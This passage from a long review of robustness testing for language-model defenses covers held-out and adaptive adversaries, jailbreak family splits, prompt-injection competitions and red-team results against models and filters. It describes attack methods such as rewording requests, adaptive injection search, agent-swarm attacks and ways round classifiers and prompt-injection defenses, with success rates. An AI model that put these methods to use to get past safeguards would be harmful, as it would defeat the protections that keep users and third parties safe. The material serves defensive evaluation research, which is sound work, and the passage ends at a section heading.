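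Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. That search could find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, but it targeted jailbreaks, so it doesn't test for prompt injections that GPT-Red misses.

### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI came closer to a proper test of unfamiliar adversaries with its next model, Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an adversary that had supplied no training data. OpenAI describes Astra's refusal rates on these tests as high.

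The difference in refusal rates between the two halves would be the most useful number for detecting overfitting. A model that refused every attack from familiar adversaries and 90% of those from the held-out one would score 95% overall, which hides the 10-point gap. The comparison with earlier models also favors Astra, because the adversaries had written the prompts to jailbreak those earlier models.

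In a second test, adversaries could respond to Astra's answers over several turns and make repeated attempts. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI held these adversaries out of training, describes them as quite different from the training adversaries, and reports that Astra did better than earlier models. This is better evidence of general robustness than anything in the GPT-Red results for GPT-5.6, although these adversaries hadn't trained against Astra either.

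OpenAI continued to use GPT-Red's approach to train against prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 99.79% of indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23% of the indirect ones, so the failure rate on indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, supplied attacks from outside OpenAI. On 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3.5 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

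The improvement was much larger against OpenAI's own adversary than against outside attacks, which is what overfitting would produce. But the two tests used different scenarios, and real attempts vary in their chance of success, so the difference could have other causes. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement on Gray Swan's attacks. Those attacks dated from the first months of 2026, before either model's release, so nobody had designed them to beat Astra.

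A good result for one model may not hold for others in the same family. In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models in Astra's family. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99% on direct injections but resisted only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, GPT-6 Sol failed almost 14 times as often as Astra on indirect injections, a difference that did not appear in the direct injection results.

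## Holding out jailbreak families and later attacks

Few researchers can train an adversary as strong as GPT-Red, but anyone can collect published jailbreaks and keep some out of a defender's training. A tester can leave out a whole family of attacks, or train on attacks known before a certain date and test on later ones.

### Family splits and date splits

In a family split, the tester trains a separate defender for each attack family, leaving that family out of the training, and then attacks the defender with it. The tester also runs an ordinary random split, where every family appears in both training and testing. The gap between the two results shows how much the defender depends on having trained on the same family of attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses both designs to test detectors for attacks involving AI agents, with five random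 splits and seven that each remove one family. When it removes a family, it also removes the harmless sessions from the same machines, so a detector can't do well just by recognizing a machine.

Splitting the data by date is closer to what a defender faces after release. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023 and tested it on prompts from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

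That average probably understates how badly the detector did on new attacks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, each combined with many different harmful requests, and the researchers sampled popular templates more often. Prompts from the final months can therefore include templates the detector had already trained on. Testers who split data by date should report a separate result for attacks that first appeared after the cutoff. Piet and colleagues also assumed that nobody was designing attacks to evade the detector, so their figures don't cover a determined adversary.

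### When a new name is not a new family

A family split tests very little if a near copy of the held-out attack stays in the training data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses a collection with twelve "families". Three of them apply the same persuasion technique and differ in which language model wrote the text. Holding out one of these while training on the other two would mostly test whether the defender recognizes the technique when a different model writes the text. The collection also includes PAIR and TAP, two closely related attacks in which a language model refines the prompts. The paper itself sorts the twelve families into eight groups.

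It is better to group attacks by how they change the request that reaches the defender than by name or author. The tester can then check the groups by experiment. Suppose attack B succeeds 60% of the time against an undefended model and 10% of the time after the model trains on B. If training on attack A alone lowers B's success rate to 15%, it gives 45 of the 50 points of protection that training on B gives, and the two attacks belong in one family. If it lowers the rate only to 55%, B belongs in a separate family. The tester should run this check on a different model from the defender under test. Otherwise, the families would be defined by where that defender's robustness fails to carry over.

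Broader families make the test harder. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into three categories, based on obfuscation, code and templates, and tests an existing detector on one attack from each. But with only one attack per category, the result depends heavily on which attack the tester picks.

A near-perfect score on a family split is a reason to check whether the families really differ. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* held out each of four families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average with no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal of making a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The detector may have learned to recognize that goal, which would be useful, or some feature the four attack collections happen to share. Testing it on a fifth collection from an unrelated source would help show which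 it learned.

### A precedent in image classification

Computer vision researchers faced this problem before language model researchers did. In vision, an adversary changes an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A single-step attack calculates the change once from the classifier's gradient, and a multi-step attack repeats the calculation.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that a classifier trained on single-step attacks appeared to resist them only because training had made its gradient uninformative for calculating attacks. It was still vulnerable to attacks calculated on other models, which caused more errors than attacks calculated on the classifier itself. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports that such classifiers were also vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and attributes this to overfitting to the single-step adversary.

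In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark of attacks that defenses had not been trained against, including four that they invented. The defenses they tested gave little protection against these.

### R2D2 and the attack it trained against

An early language-model example is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name. The paper's defense, R2D2, trains a 7-billion-parameter model against the gradient-based attack GCG.

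Running GCG from scratch took 20 minutes per prompt, too slow to repeat throughout training. The researchers instead kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, they improved eight of the prompts against the current model and trained the model to refuse them. They also reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep it varied. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the finished model and against Zephyr, a similar model without the defense.

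| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN (evolves human-written jailbreaks) | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 improved on every attack, by 64 points for GCG but by less than 6 for TAP. Mazeika and colleagues note that the gains were smallest for attacks unlike GCG and suggest training against several diverse attacks.

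Part of R2D2's improvement over Zephyr comes from refusing plain harmful requests more often, not from resisting attacks. Zephyr's developers hadn't trained it to refuse harmful requests, so it complied with about 65% of undisguised ones, while R2D2 complied with 14.2%. An attack that added nothing to a plain request would therefore also have succeeded much less often against R2D2.

On the benchmark's 200 simplest requests, R2D2 complied with 1% when they were undisguised and with none under GCG, but TAP still succeeded against it 76.5% of the time. Zephyr complied with 83% of the requests, both undisguised and under TAP. R2D2 had learned to refuse these requests, but this gave it little protection against TAP.

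### What the rewording result measures

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2025) reports that a simple rewording of harmful requests raised the success rate against R2D2 from 23% to 98%. But the 23% is for one attempt at each direct request, while the 98% counts a request as successful if any of 20 reworded versions drew an unsafe reply. If each version had an independent 18% chance of success, at least one of the 20 would succeed 98% of the time. A fairer comparison would also give the direct request 20 attempts.

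The rewording does matter, though. Against GPT-4o, a single reworded attempt succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 1% for a direct request.

The size of the effect also depends on which judge scores the replies. The 98% comes from GPT-4, while a second judge, which required specific harmful details, measured an increase from 21% to 56%, and a rule-based judge measured one from 34% to 79%. The rewording defeated much of R2D2's training by all three measures, but it worked "nearly always" only according to GPT-4, the most lenient judge.

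This result alone can't show that R2D2 overfit to GCG. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test Zephyr, so we don't know how much R2D2's training helped against the rewording. Models that had not trained against GCG also failed. For example, GPT-4o's rate rose from 1% to 88%, using the same measure that gave 98% for R2D2.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse reworded versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, but the share of borderline harmless requests that the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. When refusals made up 5%, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests. The test used the same rewording as the training, so it shows that developers can patch this family once they know about it, but it doesn't show whether the patch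 works against other families.

### Whether larger models transfer better

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models tested with far more capable ones. Greater size alone may not have made the newer models more robust, since Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

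Size may still help a model learn more from adversarial training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarially trained classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, mostly for tasks such as spotting spam. The adversary, GCG, added a short string to the end of each input. The researchers then tested the classifiers on other attacks:

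- BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a string at the end, became less successful at every model size.
- When GCG placed its string slightly before the end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
- When GCG placed its string at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, though the researchers ran this expensive test with only one seed.

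Robustness carried over more easily to BEAST, a different algorithm from GCG, than to GCG with its adversarial string in a new position. This is another reason to define attack families by the inputs the defender receives.

Robustness carried over less well from a weak attack to a strong one. Training on random strings lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

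Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. At every model size they studied, attacks became more successful when both sides doubled their compute, and an unfamiliar attack made this worse for the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers think it might eventually reverse. Most of their evidence comes from classifiers, and chatbots that write open-ended replies may behave differently.

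### Building new jailbreaks from old parts

More recent defenses try to cover a wider range of attacks in training. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of old techniques. If so, a developer could prepare for future attacks by training on enough combinations of known techniques.

They collected 32 papers on jailbreaks, published between November 2022 and November 2024, and automatically extracted 16,901 "skills" from them. A skill is one technique within an attack, such as presenting a request as academic research. Many skills were near duplicates, so they reduced the set to a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, which they call primitives.

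The method, sparse dictionary learning, represents each skill as a list of numbers, v, and approximates it by adding up a few dictionary entries:

v ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ,

where each d is a primitive and each w is its weight. The method looks for a dictionary that gives close approximations while keeping k small. A language model then writes a readable name and description for each primitive.

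To test their hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before August 15, 2024, and tried to rebuild the skills in later attacks from it. On average, a later skill needed only about five to seven primitives. The explanations improved as the dictionary covered more attacks and then leveled off, which they interpret as a sign that newer attacks contain less and less that is new.

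*Adversarial Déjà Vu* introduces Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which disguises harmful requests with combinations of primitives and trains a model to resist them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, ASCoT substantially reduced harmful replies to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. According to the paper's project page, an open-weight model trained with ASCoT did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families, with a similar rate of mistaken refusals.

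### From description to resistance

A defender can fail against a new attack even when the attack can be described as a combination of parts from older ones. KataGo, for example, had trained on the cyclic attack and still lost most of its games to a version with a larger ring. Resistance depends on whether the defender has learned the parts in a form it can recognize in new combinations.

A dictionary of 397 primitives contains about 80 billion different sets of five, and each set can be written as a prompt in many ways. Training cannot cover them all, so ASCoT depends on the model generalizing from a tiny sample.

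The dictionary might also be flexible enough to describake almost anything, in which case the plateau would reflect the measure's limit rather than a lack of new ideas among attackers. Researchers could check this by using the dictionary to rebuild techniques unrelated to jailbreaks, such as ordinary methods of persuasion or teaching. If it worked just as well on those, its success with later jailbreaks would be weak evidence about whether they were new.

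*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* gives a more direct reason for caution, because its attacks grew out of published ideas and still often beat recent defenses. It extracted those ideas from a large collection of jailbreak research, gave them to an adversary, and trained it to find new strategies. After one round, the adversary's attacks succeeded 73% of the time against a model with one recent defense and 57% of the time against a model with another. But neither defense had trained on combinations of skills as ASCoT does.

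The best support for Dabas and colleagues' inference therefore comes from the defense's performance rather than the dictionary. They found that covering more skills improved robustness in a way that adding data alone did not, and that resisting complex attacks required training on combinations of skills. Both results suggest that the model learned something reusable.

The date split makes this evidence stronger than a test on familiar attacks, but the split was retrospective. The researchers released their work in 2025, when the later attacks were already public, so knowing about those attacks could have influenced their choices. A stricter test would freeze the defense and evaluate it on attacks that appear afterward. Even a defense that passes this test can fail against an adversary that adapts to it.

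*Steering Beyond the Support* uses no jailbreak prompts in training, so every jailbreak family is held out. Its method simulates the internal states that a jailbreak might produce in a model and learns to push those states back toward refusal. Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known families. But the method's developers, too, could have known the test attacks in advance.

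### Retraining after a new attack appears

Another approach is to accept that some new attacks will succeed and to patch the defense quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) tested this with six jailbreak strategies. They gave the defense one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and used these to retrain a filter that screens incoming prompts.

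The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Without the generated examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3% with the full set. The result shows that one example can protect against close variants of an attack, but it doesn't show protection against new families, because the unseen variants belonged to the same six strategies.

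A defense that updates itself can also keep up with gradual changes in attacks. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, using its own predictions as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, matching the result of retraining with human labels. They expect the method to fail against a completely new kind of attack, because the detector would label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

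*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid-response system that the security company Sangfor has used in its product since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. The system then writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them and retrains the filter, all within 16 to 24 hours. The previous manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

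The six updates in the paper also test transfer, because the researchers scored every version of the filter on every threat, including threats it had not yet trained on. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The first threat is missing because no update came before the one for that threat.

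| Threat, in order of update | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical-notation jailbreak | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates for other threats raised the filter's score on a given threat by only 3 to 11 points, and most of the improvement came from the update for that threat. Even after five updates, two of them for other jailbreak techniques, the filter scored only 68.7 on the mathematical-notation jailbreak. The researchers chose threats that were getting past the filter, which partly explains the low early scores. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, and most of the test prompts came from the company's own traffic. But the pattern was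 similar on a separate set that reproduced a published mathematical-notation attack, where the filter scored 71.5 originally, 77.3 before the relevant update and 92.4 after it.

The system closed 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages, and staff had to take over.

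Rapid response also depends on detecting the attack. *AdaptiveGuard*, which Ming and colleagues used for comparison, updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. The two kinds of misinformation never triggered an update because those prompts looked like ordinary traffic. An attack also keeps working until a patch is ready. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many successful exchanges than to cases where one harmful answer could do serious damage.

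## Adaptive and human adversaries against language-model defenses

A patched defense usually does very well against the attack that prompted the patch. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (July 2026) that a new filter on Anthropic's model Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter works when the people who used the technique try something else.

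An adaptive adversary, human or automated, changes its method to suit the defense it faces. A fixed attack can't, even one the defender never trained on, so testing on held-out attacks can still make a defense look much better than it is. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on seven AI agents that browse the web. In each of 1,024 tasks, an agent first faced an existing prompt injection. If that failed, an automated search revised the injection and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. For six of the agents, the table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

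| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The fixed injections also rank the models in the wrong order. Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but the adaptive search succeeded against Kimi K2 three times as often as against Sonnet 5.

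Some of the increase could come from trying 64 times instead of once. If the search had only repeated the original injection, with an independent chance of success each time, it would have succeeded on at most about 32% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 27% against GPT-5.5. The actual rates are far higher, so revising the attacks must have helped. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a maximum of 73%, so repetition alone could explain the result.

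### Designing an adaptive test

In an adaptive test, the adversary proposes an attack, sees how the defender responds, and uses that response to write a better attack. The adversary's access and number of attempts depend on the claim being tested.

Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defense works. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a prompt-injection defense that relies partly on a hidden check. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

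More detailed feedback also helps attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, to attack the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The attacker succeeded in eight of 100 scenarios when it could read Argon's private reasoning, and in none when it couldn't. Outsiders usually can't see this reasoning, but developers can show it to their own testers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI doing this to find attacks before outsiders do.

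A good design also separates the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of the attack itself. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defense that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The researchers developed one set of attacks against ordinary text, replayed them against the defense, and developed another set directly against the defense. The gap in success rates between the replayed attacks and the new ones shows how much a fixed test would have understated the risk. The researchers also hired seven experts, who spent 144 hours on the task at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 attacks the experts submitted, 386 beat at least one model, with or without the defense.

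Testers should replay old attacks even when they have adaptive ones. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried three automated attack methods against eight defenses in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Adaptive attacks did at least as well as replayed ones in 16 of the 24 combinations, but worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defenses only mislead the search for attacks, as happened with image classifiers trained on single-step attacks. A report should therefore use whichever result is worse for the defender.

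Evaluators should check apparently successful attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an adversary that learns from an automated score can raise the score without achieving its goal.

### Twelve defenses that had reported low failure rates

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with four classes of adversary. One used the model's gradients to edit prompts, another trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and a third had a language model repeatedly revise the most promising attacks. The fourth consisted of more than 500 people competing online for $20,000 in prizes.

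The researchers chose the adversaries they thought most likely to beat each defense. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table gives the main automated results.

| Type of defense | Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
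| Changes to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |

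With Data Sentinel in place, the model performed the task the adversary had substituted for the user's about as accurately as it did without the defense.

Three of the defenses trained their models on attacks. Meta SecAlign trains a model to ignore injected instructions. The reported success rate against it was 2% for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, but an adversary trained by reinforcement learning beat it on every request in the test.

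Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to earlier ones in image classification, where training produced meaningful robustness only when developers kept optimizing the attacks against the model as it learned, and even then only against the kind of attack they used. This supports co-training over training on a fixed collection of attacks, but co-training does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of attack.

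AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested only with this fixed attack could have added a useless defense and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%.

### Were the tests too harsh?

Real adversaries have limited budgets, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if someone can break it by running ordinary hardware for a day. Most of their successful attacks also needed few attempts. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, but the median successful attack took between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

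The objection is stronger when it concerns access. Nasr and colleagues gave the search access to the filters' confidence scores, which a company could hide. A company can also ban users whose attempts set off its filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI turned off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finding one. A test without bans is still useful for finding weaknesses, but it overstates how easily an outsider could exploit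 them.

Another objection is that the 12 results aren't comparable, and Nasr and colleagues agree. They used different benchmarks for different defenses, and the underlying model also matters. The same search, on the same tasks, beat Spotlighting 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Developers therefore can't use the table to choose a defense.

A defense that fails can still force the adversary to make more attempts. Meta SecAlign was trained from Llama 3.3 70B, so we can compare the two. Training lowered the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%, but it raised the median number of attempts before a success from 14 to 37. The extra attempts probably wouldn't stop an automated adversary, but they might matter more if each attempt risked a ban.

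PIGuard lowered the success rate more, from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### Gemini's adversarial training

Google DeepMind reported that an adaptive test changed its assessment of Gemini 2.5's resistance to prompt injection. Shi and colleagues trained the model on prompt injections, then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Because the prompts involved tools that were absent from the adversarial training, this seemed to be good evidence that the defense had generalized.

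The researchers then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives success rates for three automated methods of stealing a passport number through an email tool or a calendar tool. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
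| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, training lowered the attack success rate by 47 percentage points. But an adversary can choose the method that works best, which was TAP in every case. Training lowered TAP's success rate by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive test, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

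Even this test was easier than one with an unfamiliar adversary, because the training had also included attacks from all three methods. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much the training protects against other methods.

Adding a second defense, a prompt warning the model not to reveal private information, helped far more. It cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of this protection came from the warning, since the rate for the older Gemini 2.0 with the same warning was 10.8%. But the test involved stealing information in a single step, and Shi and colleagues think the warning may be overfit to that simple setting. It could also interfere when a user wants the model to share private information.

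"Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections" reports that attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 each to develop. It also reports that more capable versions of Gemini were not reliably more robust, and that better instruction-following sometimes made a model easier to attack.

### Public tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen both what users write and what the model replies. The filters are trained on data that a language model generates from written rules. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that got detailed answers to all ten, and nobody found one. But that version of the filters refused too many harmless requests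 to be practical.

A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests. Anthropic put it online for a week in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody got past all eight, so results like this should be reported with the total effort participants spent.

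On his blog, Simon Willison objected to the goal of the first test, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results of the public demonstration support his point, since 339 people got past the first question but only four got past the last. Partial jailbreaks matter if one answer could cause serious harm, but less so if an adversary would need help with every step of a long process.

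The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and patched weaknesses.

Its next version checks each reply together with the request that led to it, and also uses signals from inside the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the old one, and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use. The evidence on robustness is encouraging, but the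 testers spent less than half as many hours as participants in the public demonstration, where the first complete success came only on the sixth day.

Automated adversaries have since caught up with human ones in attacking language-model defenses. In February 2026, UK AISI announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to beat Constitutional Classifiers, which people had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of attempts. The only feedback the attack needs is whether the system blocks an input.

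### A competition with 13 models

Gray Swan ran a larger competition on prompt injection in late 2025, with support from several AI developers and UK AISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

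Participants beat all 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Some of that growth may come from reworded copies of earlier attacks, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

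These rates come from somewhat artificial conditions. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real adversary often lacks. But they could plant only one piece of text and couldn't follow up after the agent responded.

The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker defender, worked on Opus 4.5. A panel of attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, so a panel should include attacks that beat the most robust models available.

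The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because real adversaries do. Gray Swan has followed this approach by holding five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

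### Do automated adversaries now beat people?

People still outperformed automated search in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 comparison, collectively succeeding in all 29 scenarios while the search succeeded in 69%. But the human result combines attempts by many people, up to several hundred per scenario, and the search ran only once. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because some scenarios are harder than others.

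The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

Evidence from 2026 favors automated adversaries over human testers. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded far more often than human testers' on scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, though Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean it is better than people at everything. OpenAI had already reported that an automated adversary found strategies that appeared neither in the company's human testing nor in outside reports.

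The most recent results come from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their adversary is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes as they search for prompt injections. The table shows how often the group succeeded in 100 scenarios when all the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Defender | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
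| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon was by far the most robust, but its robustness depended on the attack budget and the adversary. Roughly doubling the number of attempts raised the attack success rate from 13% to 34%. When the attacking agents ran on any of three earlier Gemini models, they never beat Argon within 150 attempts, so a tester with only those models would have reported a perfect score for Argon. The open-weight models, tested here by a company other than their developers, failed almost completely.

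The scenarios differ from real attacks in ways that probably raise the success rate. The adversary's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and a model might resist a harmful action more strongly. The researchers also turned off the defenses that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defenses on, a version of the adversary running on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

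Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may be nearing its limit, because attacks from Gray Swan's competitions succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this figure comes from replaying attacks that people wrote for other models. Like results from any fixed set of attacks, it doesn't show what skilled people could do if they studied the new models directly.

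People can also look for weaknesses outside the model. In 2025, CAISI's experts found two software flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a prompt injection. According to OpenAI, the attack worked about half the time and could have let an adversary control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI's experts used ChatGPT Agent itself to help, but an automated search that can change only the text of an injection would not have found this attack.

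Automated adversaries are probably now better than most human testers at writing prompt injections, but nobody has yet shown that they beat the best experts when both have the same frozen defender, goals, feedback and time. Gray Swan's latest bounty may provide the human results for such a comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents in the software that customers use.

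## Scoring the test and reading a low failure rate

Human and automated tests both measure how often attacks succeed. A low success rate may mean that the defender resists attacks in general, but it may also mean that the tester chose weak adversaries, stopped too early, relied on a judge that misses harmful replies, or tested a model that refuses almost everything.

### Retained gain

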